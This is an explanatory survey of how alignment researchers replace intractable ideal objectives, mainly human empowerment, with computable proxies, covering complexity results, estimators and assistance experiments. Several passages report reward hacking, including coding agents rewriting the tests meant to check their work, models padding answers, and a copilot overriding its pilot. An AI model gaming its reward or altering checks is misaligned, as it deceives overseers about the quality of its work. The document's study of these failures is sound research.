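# Intractable alignment objectives and the proxies used in their place

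## Ideal objectives, proxies and the ways they can differ

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Several proposals start from an ideal objective, the quantity a system would maximise if computation, information and human time were unlimited. Nobody can compute these quantities outside toy problems, so researchers instead use a proxy, a quantity or procedure they can compute. How well the resulting systems behave depends a good deal on how much the proxy differs from the ideal objective.

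In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot helping a person walk to a particular cell on a grid where heavy blocks stood in the way. The robot could see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it could slide each block into a free neighbouring cell. One version of the robot guessed the goal by keeping a probability for each candidate and updating these after every step the person took. Sometimes it guessed wrong and slid a block onto the goal cell. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the robot nothing more to learn from, and they stayed like that until the simulation ran out of time.

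Alignment researchers have proposed at least four ideal objectives for such a robot. The first is to maximise the person's empowerment, which is the largest mutual information achievable between the person's actions and the resulting future state. Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one variable by knowing another, so a person who can reliably reach any of eight cells has 3 bits of empowerment. The second is to carry out its task while keeping its total impact small, where impact means everything its actions change in the world compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. The third is to be the Bayes-optimal assistant, which maximises the person's expected reward given a prior over goals and everything observed so far. The fourth is to do what a human judge would approve after unlimited scrutiny of the plan and of every argument for and against it.

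### Decision processes and hidden goals

Researchers usually model problems like this one as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state is the full situation at one moment, here the positions of the person and the blocks. At each step the agent picks an action, such as sliding one block to the left, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent also receives a number called the reward at each step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the best policy yields the most total reward on average, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

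The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following a given policy, usually the best one. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through an example with a corridor of three cells. An agent tries to step left or right. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns 1 and ends the task, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Let Q be the value of stepping right from the middle cell. With probability 0.8 the agent collects 1, and with probability 0.2 it faces the same problem one step later, which is worth 0.9Q. So Q = 0.8 + 0.18Q, which gives Q of about 0.98. Stepping left from the middle has a Q-value of about 0.79, because the agent then has to walk back. An agent that has all the Q-values can choose the action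 with the highest one without further planning.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent gets only clues about the state. It can summarise everything it has seen in a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update that belief by Bayes' rule. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a sensor that reports which of two rooms holds an object and is right 85 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, one report of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 0.85, and a second report of "left" raises it to 0.97. The robot can infer a person's goal in the same way, treating the goal as the hidden state and the person's footsteps as sensor readings, if it has a human model, which is a rule that predicts what a person with a given goal would do.

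*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this setup into what researchers now call an assistance game. The human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameters that determine it. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to get coffee for that person, without copying the desire for coffee. Researchers still use this formulation. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot helps a person build a Tetris shape out of blocks, and only the person knows which shape.

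### What a hardness result says

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names takes 44,850 lookups, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

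PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The larger class NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the lower classes in terms of a judge with limited time. The judge can answer questions in P without help, check answers to questions in NP when given the evidence, and settle questions in PSPACE by listening to two perfect opponents argue.

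Decision-making problems fall into the same hierarchy of complexity classes. Earlier work had shown that solving an MDP over a limited number of steps is P-complete and solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, where "complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) proves that the problem becomes NEXP-complete when two or more agents each act on their own private observations. An assistance game has two agents, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce it to a POMDP because the goal is the only thing that one player sees and the other does not.

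POMDPs are much harder to solve than MDPs because there are so many possible histories. With two actions and two observations per step, there are about a million histories of length ten, and the number of deterministic policies for a problem of that length has more than 105,000 digits. A belief summarises a single history but does not reduce the number of possible histories.

No polynomial-time algorithm exists for the decentralised problem, because mathematicians have proved that NEXP is larger than P. For POMDPs the same conclusion is only very likely, because it depends on P differing from PSPACE, which nobody has proved. The stronger statement that P differs from NP is also unproved, although Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence in it at 96 percent.

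These results also all concern the worst case. PSPACE-completeness means that, if P and PSPACE differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every POMDP. It doesn't settle whether the POMDPs a household robot faces are easy, and it usually doesn't settle whether a nearly optimal policy is easy to find. Fortnow notes that even if P equals NP, the algorithms for NP problems could be too slow to use, and that if they differ, existing software could still work well on the cases people care about.

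An algorithm can be faster in theory without being faster in practice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, requires exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that this algorithm still tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it gives no speed-up on anything a computer could store.

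Conversely, a problem in P can still be impractical to solve. The time to solve an MDP is polynomial in the number of states, but a five-by-five grid with one person and four identical blocks has 265,650 states, and with eight blocks it has over 18 million. Hardness also sometimes extends to approximate answers. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi, 2026) shows that in a repeated assistance game it is computationally intractable to guarantee more than about 63 percent of the best achievable reward.

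### Computation, information and human time

People call all four ideals "intractable", but in different senses. Sometimes the computation is too large. Sometimes the calculation needs a fact that nobody has, such as the true reward function of the person the robot is helping. Sometimes the ideal requires more human attention than anyone can supply.

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separates a lack of information from a lack of computing power. A robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, but only the human knows θ. If the robot treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its best choice is 50 of each, because that is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 of either item is worth 45 on average. If θ is in fact 0.9, 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. The robot would need evidence about θ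 to recover the missing 31, for instance from watching what the human makes first. A faster computer would not help, because the arithmetic is already trivial.

The Bayes-optimal assistant is therefore an odd case. Its definition already allows for ignorance of the reward θ, but it still requires a prior and a human model, and nobody knows the correct ones.

Limited human time matters most for the ideal of unlimited scrutiny. Irving and colleagues expect to have too few human hours to judge every debate even in training, and suggest training a model to predict the human verdicts. Those predictions would be a second proxy inside the first. Scrutiny also can't supply missing information. In their example, if nobody reveals how a coin landed, a judge can't learn whether it was heads from any amount of argument.

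| Ideal | Computation | Missing information | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full empowerment | Heavy: a search over all ways of choosing long action sequences | How the world responds to the person's actions; the goal plays no part | None in the definition |
| Total impact | Heavy: predicting every effect, with the action and without it | An accurate model of the whole world | Some, if people must say which changes count |
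| Bayes-optimal assistant | Heavy: planning over every belief the robot might reach | The right prior and human model | Some, for each demonstration or answer |
| Verdict after unlimited scrutiny | Heavy: finding the best argument and the best reply at every turn | Facts that nobody can show the judge | The main obstacle |

Better algorithms and faster hardware help only with the first column. Data helps with the second, but Garrido-Merchán notes that if planning is hard even with a perfect model, no amount of data makes it easy.

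### Three errors behind one failure

Specification error is the difference between what people want and the ideal objective. Approximation error is the difference between the ideal objective and its proxy. Training error is the difference between the best policy under the proxy and the policy that training finds. Any of these errors could lead to a policy that puts the block on the person's goal.

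Suppose the robot computes empowerment exactly and has to leave a block either in a dead-end corner or in a corridor. A block in the corner cuts the person off from one cell, and a block in the corridor cuts them off from several, so the robot picks the corner. But the corner is where the person wanted to go. This is specification error, because empowerment counts all cells equally even though the person cares more about some than others. A robot that infers goals can fail in the same way if its prior leaves out the true goal. Du and colleagues tested such a robot with two candidate goals and a person in the middle of the grid with blocks on all four sides. The person reached the goal in every trial when the true goal was on the robot's list, and in 55 percent of trials when it was missing.

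Even if empowerment is the right ideal, using a proxy for it can introduce approximation error. Du and colleagues also tried a proxy that measures how widely the person's simulated end positions spread out. When the person started in a corner, the success rate was 99 percent with the proxy and 100 percent with empowerment computed directly. They attribute the difference to inaccurate scores, which occasionally led the robot to block the goal. The error looks small here, but the grid was tiny enough to compute empowerment exactly.

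Training error would look the same to an observer. The proxy might score the blocked layout below an open one, and the robot might still block the goal because similar layouts were rare in training.

To find out which error occurred, a researcher can first search for a policy with a higher proxy score than the trained one. If such a policy exists and leaves the goal open, the error is in the training. If the blocked layout has the best proxy score, the next step is to compute the ideal on a small enough grid. If the ideal ranks an open layout higher, the error is in the proxy. If the ideal also ranks the blocked layout first, the error is in the ideal, and no improvement to the proxy or the training will help. In large problems the second step is often impossible, which is why it is unclear whether many experiments tested an ideal or only its proxy. The errors can also cancel, so a crude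 proxy for a badly chosen ideal may work better than the ideal would have.

### Guarantees and intuitions

Some proxies are mathematically linked to the ideal objective. For example, researchers have derived lower bounds on empowerment, which in information theory is a channel capacity. If an accurately computed bound is 3 bits, the person has at least 3 bits of control. But an option with a higher bound may still have a lower true value. Suppose one layout has a bound of 2 bits and a true value of 2, while another has a bound of 1 and a true value of 3. A robot that maximises the bound would choose the first layout, even though the second gives the person more control. Limiting the proxy's error in both directions gives a stronger guarantee. If the proxy is always within ε of the ideal, the policy with the best proxy score falls short of the best possible ideal score by at most 2ε.

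Other proxies keep only the intuition behind the ideal objective. Du and colleagues measure spread using variance, which can be higher even when empowerment is lower. A person who can reach exactly two cells, ten steps to the left or ten to the right, has 1 bit of control and a variance of 100. A person who can reach any of nine adjacent cells in a row has about 3.2 bits and a variance below 7. Du and colleagues state that their proxy assumes noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions. They also compared the proxy with the known empowerment of a pendulum, and both peak when the pendulum stands upright. That is some reason to trust the proxy on similar systems, but it doesn't show how large the error could be on others.

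In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play and a suitable polynomial-time algorithm as judge, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. They call this result only an analogy for human judges and trained debaters, where the method depends on the empirical claim that telling a lie in a debate is harder than refuting one.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score while the true objective gets worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat the textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward, which combines specification and approximation error. Early in training the two rewards tend to rise together.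 Stronger optimisation then pushes the system towards outputs unlike the examples that shaped the proxy, where a high score no longer indicates quality. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey's examples include language models that pad their answers because longer answers tended to get high ratings, and coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. Because the fault is in the objective, a training method that finds higher-scoring policies can make reward hacking worse.

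## Estimating human empowerment when it cannot be computed exactly

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), defined empowerment as a channel capacity. In information theory, a sender puts a signal into a channel and a receiver gets a version of it that noise may have garbled. The channel capacity is the largest mutual information between the two signals, over all the ways the sender could choose what to send. Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's next n actions as the signal sent and its sensor reading n steps later as the signal received. For a person in state s, with the resulting state s′ in place of the sensor reading, empowerment is

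E(s) = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s′ | a, s) log₂ [ p(s′ | a, s) / p(s′ | s) ]

Here p(a) is the probability of choosing the action sequence a, p(s′ | s) is the probability of s′ averaged over the sequences, and the sum runs over every pair of a sequence and a resulting state. The logarithm is positive when a sequence makes an outcome more likely than it is on average. If a hundred actions all have the same result, every logarithm is zero and so is the empowerment. If four actions lead to four different states, choosing evenly among them gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Because the maximum is taken over every possible p(a), empowerment measures what a person could do, regardless of what they actually do.

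The formula contains no goal, so a robot can try to raise a person's empowerment without guessing what they want. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, and a robot that infers goals opens B by mistake. A robot that raises empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not raise empowerment further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. In training, Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to a reward for things unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions.

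The designer still has to decide which differences count as different states. On an open grid, an agent that can take five steps can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push. Near the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits if the sensor recorded the box's position, but stayed at 5.93 if it recorded only the agent's own position.

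### The cost of an exact answer

On the same grid, the agent has five actions: it can step in any of four directions or stay put. Within n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. For 20 steps, that is 841 cells, which gives about 9.7 bits of empowerment, but there are 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, action sequences.

If each action always has the same result in a given state, empowerment can be computed without listing every action sequence. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that it is then the logarithm of the number of reachable states. A program can find these by growing the set of reachable cells one step at a time, which means checking about 27,000 moves here. The shortcut fails when results are uncertain, because empowerment then depends on how much the outcomes of different sequences overlap. A full table of outcome probabilities for the 20-step problem would have about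 8 × 10^16 entries. Reading it once at a billion entries per second would take two and a half years, and a robot would need a new table for every layout it was considering.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard method for noisy worlds, makes many passes over the possible action sequences. It starts by giving every sequence the same probability. For each sequence it calculates d, which measures, in bits, how much that sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcomes. It multiplies the sequence's probability by 2^d, rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1, and repeats until the average of d stops changing.

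Suppose a person can go left, go right, or toss a coin to decide. At first each option has probability 1/3. Going left or right has a d of 1 bit and the coin toss has a d of 0, so the average is 0.67. After one update the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the average is 0.8. After the next it is 0.89, and it approaches the correct value of 1 bit as the probability of the coin toss approaches 0. The average is always a lower bound on the capacity and the largest d is always an upper bound, so the error in the average is at most the gap between them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) used this gap to compute capacities to within about a hundred-millionth of a bit in problems with eight actions and five outcomes.

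Even this calculation usually simplifies the problem. Most work on empowerment uses "open-loop" action sequences, which the agent fixes in advance and carries out without adjusting to what happens. A person who slips on the third step can correct on the fourth. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a definition that allows such corrections, and it never gives a lower value than the open-loop definition.

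A longer horizon can also make the measure less useful. Salge and colleagues consider a maze of 100 cells with a horizon of 100 steps. The agent can reach every cell from every other cell within that horizon, so empowerment is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, everywhere. If the agent were a person, a robot maximising that person's empowerment would have no reason to prefer them to be in one cell rather than another.

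### Estimates from samples

The simplest way to avoid listing every sequence is to try some at random. In the block-moving grid, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final positions of the person and the blocks. This Monte Carlo method still counts reachable states but may miss some.

Without noise, the count can be too low but never too high, and it misses the states that are hardest to reach. On the open grid, only one of the 9.5 × 10^13 action sequences ends 20 cells to the right of the start. Random steps mostly cancel out, so 1,000 samples would typically find fewer than 200 of the 841 cells. The estimate would then be about 7.5 bits, when the true value is 9.7. With noise, the count can also be too high. If wind carries a person to one of eight cells regardless of what they do, the count gives 3 bits, but their empowerment is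 zero.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced counting with a guessing problem. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the actions before seeing the outcome, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They trained a neural network, the decoder, to look at the starting state and the final state and assign a probability q to each action sequence that might have connected them. This gives a lower bound:

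I(a; s′ | s) ≥ H(a) + average of log₂ q(a | s′, s)

H(a) is the entropy of the actions, which measures the uncertainty about them in bits. With four equally likely actions that lead to four different places, H(a) is 2 bits. A perfect decoder always gives the true action a probability of 1, so the second term is zero and the bound is 2 bits. If the decoder can only distinguish left from right, and gives probability 1/2 to each of two actions, the bound falls to 1 bit even though the person has as much control as before. A robot maximising this bound would therefore favour situations where the decoder is accurate.

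Training alternates between fitting the decoder to recorded experience and shifting the distribution over actions towards sequences that the decoder can identify. Both steps need only samples of the world's responses, not their probabilities. To save time, Mohamed and Rezende then estimate empowerment with another network, which they fit to the result of this optimisation. This network can overestimate or underestimate that result, so its output is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on empowerment.

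The number of samples limits how much mutual information an estimator can certify, however good its network is. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that a high-confidence lower bound that holds for every distribution needs a number of samples exponential in the size of the bound. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) puts the largest such bound at the logarithm of the number of samples. About a thousand samples could therefore certify at most 10 bits, which would be enough for the small grid, but certifying 40 bits would take about a trillion. A method can do better only by assuming something about the distribution.

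### Continuous worlds and the variance proxy

When positions are real numbers, counting distinct states no longer makes sense, because almost every simulated outcome is different. Without noise, the exact capacity can be infinite, because one real number can carry unlimited information. Rounding makes the capacity finite but can make equivalent positions appear to differ in empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2. If a program rounds its position to the nearest whole number, the agent seems to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere.

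A common approach is to assume that the outcome is a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise, and to limit the strength of the actions. The problem then splits into separate channels with known capacities, and the water-filling algorithm divides the available strength among them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still estimates empowerment this way and adds sensor noise to keep the capacity finite. Salge and colleagues give no error bound for worlds that are only roughly linear.

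Du and colleagues used the variance of simulated final states because they needed something fast enough to compute while a person was at the controls. The linear-Gaussian case helps explain why this can work, and why their assumptions about noise matter. For a single channel, capacity is ½ log₂ (total variance / noise variance), so if the noise is constant, the situation with the larger total variance also has the larger capacity. If the noise differs between situations, the order can change. A total variance of 16 with a noise variance of 1 gives 2 bits, while a total variance of 20 with a noise variance of 10 gives only half a bit. The variance proxy is higher in the second situation, so a robot could raise its score by making the person's movements less predictable.

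The proxy can also fail without any noise, because variance depends on the distance between outcomes, while mutual information depends only on whether they can be told apart. The earlier comparison of two distant cells with nine adjacent ones showed this, but four outcomes are enough. A person who can end up at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5 has 2 bits of empowerment and a variance of 1.25, while someone limited to −10 and +10 has 1 bit and a variance of 100. Spreading the four positions out to −15, −5, 5 and 15 raises their variance to 125, above the two-position case, but leaves empowerment at 2 bits.

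### Measuring the control a person uses

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) drops the maximisation over possible behaviour. It defines effective empowerment as the mutual information between the person's current action and a future state, given how the person and the robot actually behave. The future state lies a random number of steps ahead, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the average number. The robot maximises the discounted sum of these values over time. Estimating them requires only recordings of real behaviour.

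Empowerment and effective empowerment can differ greatly. A person with four actions that lead to four distinguishable outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment. If they choose one action 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time, their effective empowerment is only 0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01), or about 0.24 bits. A robot that removed the three rare options would reduce the person's effective empowerment by only that 0.24 bits, even if one of those options was the emergency exit.

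A robot rewarded for effective empowerment could also gain by blocking the outcome the person nearly always wants. If the person then chooses evenly among the other three outcomes, full empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.58, but effective empowerment rises from 0.24 bits to 1.58.

In other cases effective empowerment gives the better answer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a world with four goals and seven switches that are unrelated to any goal. One robot policy leaves the switches working but prevents the person from moving towards any goal, while another freezes the switches but lets the person reach every goal. Over three steps, full empowerment is 9 bits under the first policy and 3.7 under the second, so a robot maximising it would make all four goals unreachable. The calculation is exact, so this is a specification error. A person pursuing their goal never touches the switches,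 so their effective empowerment, the control they actually exercise, is zero under the first policy and 2 bits under the second.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the quantities in random one-step worlds with eight actions, five outcomes and no irrelevant switches. The simulated person had one of the five outcomes as their goal and always took the best action for it. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, and realised information, the information the person's actions carried about the outcome, averaged 0.497 bits. The two measures agreed on the best of 50 states in 57.8 percent of the worlds. When they disagreed, the loss was usually small, because the state with the highest realised information ranked on average at the 98th percentile for capacity.

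Myers and colleagues estimate effective empowerment with contrastive learning. Neural networks turn situations and future states into vectors (lists of numbers) and learn to match each situation with the future that followed it. One vector represents the current state, the robot's action and the person's action. A second represents only the current state and the robot's action, and a third represents the future state. After training, the inner product of a situation's vector and a future's vector is large when that future is likely to follow.

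The inner product computed with the person's action, minus the one computed without it, gives the logarithm of a probability ratio. If a future state has probability 0.5 after the person's action and 0.125 when that action is unknown, the ratio is 4 and the logarithm is 2 bits. The robot receives this difference as its reward and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. The result is off by an unknown constant, so it does not measure how many bits of control a person has. It can still rank policies, as long as the robot cannot change how long an episode lasts.

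Contrastive estimates also have an upper limit. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) analyses the training objective that Myers and colleagues use. The estimate of mutual information it yields cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. This limit could matter even though one action out of five carries at most 2.3 bits, because the method gets that small number by subtracting two others, and both of those also reflect how much the current state reveals about the future. In a complex world that could be far more than 8 bits, and small errors in each number could be larger than the difference between them.

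The method also requires the robot to observe the person's actions, and Myers and colleagues assume that the robot and the person see the same state. They warn that a robot able to restrict its own observations might learn to hack the reward.

### An upper bound for language-model assistants

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies effective empowerment to assistants that complete a programmer's code. The programmer's action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the outcome is the future text. The mutual information between the two can't exceed the entropy of the next token, so a token that is easy to predict has little effective empowerment.

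Computing that entropy would require knowing the probability of everything the programmer might write. Ellis and colleagues instead use a pre-trained language model to estimate the probability of the token the programmer did write, and take minus the logarithm of that probability as their estimate of the entropy. For the person who chooses one option 97 percent of the time, a model with the correct probabilities would give 0.04 bits most of the time and 6.6 bits whenever they did something unusual, which averages to the entropy of 0.24 bits. If the model predicts the programmer imperfectly, the average is higher, so it remains an upper bound.

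The assistant learns to write the predictable part and then stop. The training procedure picks a random starting point in a finished program and finds the longest continuation whose total estimate stays below a threshold η. Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 with simulated programmers, which means the model must give the whole continuation a probability above 80 percent. In their study with human programmers, they used η = 4, which lowers the required probability to about 6 percent.

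This proxy keeps the idea that predictable actions exert little control, but it does not measure their consequences. An arbitrary variable name can be as hard to predict as the choice of an algorithm, and the estimate is then the same for both. The assistant may therefore leave the programmer to write the name, which takes some time. The opposite mistake could be worse. If a programmer writes a conventional line that is wrong for the particular program, the assistant learns to fill it in because it is conventional.

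### Why the direction of a bound matters

A robot that maximises a valid lower bound may miss the best option, as in the earlier example of two layouts, but the person's empowerment is guaranteed to be at least as high as the bound. Maximising an upper bound gives no such guarantee, because the robot may find a situation where the bound is high but the person's true empowerment is zero.

An upper bound on empowerment is suited to showing that a person has little control, which is how Ellis and colleagues use theirs. If the estimate for a piece of boilerplate is near zero, the programmer gives up little effective empowerment by letting the assistant write it. A high estimate does not show that empowerment is high, so the assistant may stop at a point where the programmer has no important decision to make.

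| Estimate | Relation to the true value |
|---|---|
| Blahut–Arimoto, stopped early | Slightly low, with a known limit on the error |
| Count of sampled final states | Too low without noise; possibly too high with it |
| Variational bound | Too low unless the decoder is perfect, apart from sampling error |
| Variance of final states | No fixed relation |
| Exact effective empowerment | At or below full empowerment for the same action and future |
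| Contrastive estimate | Effective empowerment plus an unknown constant and learning error |
| Token entropy | At or above effective empowerment; one sample can fall on either side |

Even a perfect lower bound on empowerment would not guarantee that people get what they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family deciding whether to have a child. Having a child would reduce the family's options for holidays, but an assistant should not try to prevent them from having one. Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that channel capacity also ignores people's limited rationality and gives no way to combine the interests of several people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one user can reduce the empowerment of bystanders.

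### When more empowerment means more reward

Myers and colleagues prove a theorem that connects effective empowerment to what people want. They assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the action's Q-value for that person, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Let 𝓔 be the effective empowerment, measured with natural logarithms, and let J be the reward the person obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over all the goals they might have. For γ close enough to 1,

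√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) J

where e is about 2.72. So J is at least (e/β)√𝓔. With β = 5 and 𝓔 = 0.25, for example, the average reward is at least 0.27.

The proof has two main steps. First, over a very long horizon, an action carries at most as much information about the future as it does about the person's reward function. Second, a Boltzmann-rational person's actions can reveal their reward function only if some actions are worth more to them than others. The more the actions reveal, the more the person must be gaining compared with acting at random.

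The theorem guarantees only a minimum reward, so a policy with lower effective empowerment may still yield more reward. For example, a person who always wants the same thing and always gets it acts predictably, so their effective empowerment and the guaranteed minimum are both close to zero despite their high reward. If 𝓔 stays the same, the minimum also falls as β rises, so the guarantee is weakest for people who make few mistakes.

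The proof assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed, meaning that every way of dividing a fixed total among the states is equally likely. On a grid of 25 cells, the cell with the largest reward would hold about 15 percent of the total on average, and the chance that any cell holds more than half is about one in 670,000. But the person in the block-moving task cares about only one cell. The assumption also rules out worlds like the one with the useless switches, because it makes each switch's position matter as much, on average, as anything else. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would need a correction term favouring the states people are more likely to want, and a robot would have to know something about people's goals to supply that term.

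As Myers and colleagues state it, the theorem also requires that some pair of policies can reach every state. The proof relies on a stronger condition: that under the policies actually in use, the distant future stops depending on the present. A robot that puts a block on the goal and never moves it again breaks this condition. So does any irreversible accident, which means the guarantee does not cover some of the worst things an assistant could do.

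The theorem's guarantee also depends on its model of the human, which assumes that people have already learned what their actions do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals that gives the person the intended result 90 percent of the time and otherwise fails. They then swap the commands, so that each produces the other's result. In both versions the outcome carries 0.9 bits about which goal the person was pursuing, but in the swapped version the person never succeeds. They prove that no function of this information can put a minimum on people's success. This is consistent with the theorem because a Boltzmann-rational person knows how the robot behaves and would reverse their commands.

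The long horizon changes what effective empowerment measures. As γ approaches 1, the person's current action stops affecting where they will be in the distant future. It still helps predict where they will be, but only because it reveals their goal, which shapes everything they do later. Someone's first step towards the kitchen is evidence that they will often be in the kitchen next month, but it doesn't cause them to be there. In this limit, the theorem is about how clearly actions reveal goals, which is quite different from the control that Klyubin and colleagues set out to measure.

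The theorem requires γ to be close to 1, but Myers and colleagues do not say how close. The standard setting in their experiments was 0.9, which corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead, and it is unclear whether the theorem covers experiments at that value. Ellis and colleagues set γ to 0 for their language-model assistant, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

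## Assistants trained on empowerment estimates

Researchers have seldom compared an assistant that maximises empowerment with one that maximises a proxy for it. Du and colleagues did so in 2020 in their grid of heavy blocks, where a simulated person walks greedily towards the goal. They ran 100 trials with random goals for each starting position, and a trial failed if the person had not arrived after 1,000 steps. Their empowerment robot counted sampled outcomes, so it also used an estimate, though probably an accurate one on such a small grid. In the table, the oracle is a robot that knows the goal, and the mean steps exclude failed trials.

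| Robot | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |
| Goal inference, true goal among two candidates | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, true goal missing from two candidates | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
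| Oracle | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

One failure in 100 trials is too few to show that the proxy succeeds less often, but with it the person needed 40 percent more steps from the centre and 68 percent more from the corner. The occasional blocked goal probably comes from how the loss of a single cell affects variance. Losing one nearby cell hardly changes the variance of the person's end positions, and losing a cell close to their average position raises it, whereas a count of reachable cells falls by one in both cases.

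Goal inference was the fastest method when the true goal was one of two candidates. When every cell was a candidate, which guaranteed that the true goal was included, success from the centre was only 50 percent because the robot moved blocks while still unsure where the person was going. A Bayes-optimal assistant would have weighed the risk of covering the goal, so this is a fault of the particular inference method. Du and colleagues point out that a robot that gets stuck like this could switch to maximising empowerment, which would lead it to move the block off the goal.

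### A copilot for a lunar lander

The variance proxy was quick enough to compute while people played, so Du and colleagues also tried it in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. A copilot program observed the lander's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags, and it could replace an input with its own. One copilot learned only from the game's reward for landing in the right place. Another also received a small bonus for the variance of the lander's final positions over 10 random simulated continuations.

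The bonus helped three of four simulated pilots. A pilot that chose the wrong action 30 percent of the time landed successfully in 11.6 percent of episodes when flying alone, 8.5 percent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 percent with the copilot trained on the bonus. For a pilot that mostly repeated its previous action, success rates with the two copilots were similar, at 38.4 and 37.3 percent.

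Twenty people then played 50 episodes with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed 17 percent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the one trained on empowerment. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control over the lander higher with it, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that it steadied the craft but took away some sideways control.

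The bonus roughly doubled people's success, but it is less clear whether it gave them more control. The pilot and copilot steer the same craft, and the variance of its final positions doesn't separate the pilot's influence from the copilot's. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Using exact empowerment would probably have the same effect, because a craft in the air can still reach many positions, while landing ends the game. If so, hovering is a specification error, which the landing reward kept in check when the bonus had less weight.

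### More blocks and a shared kitchen

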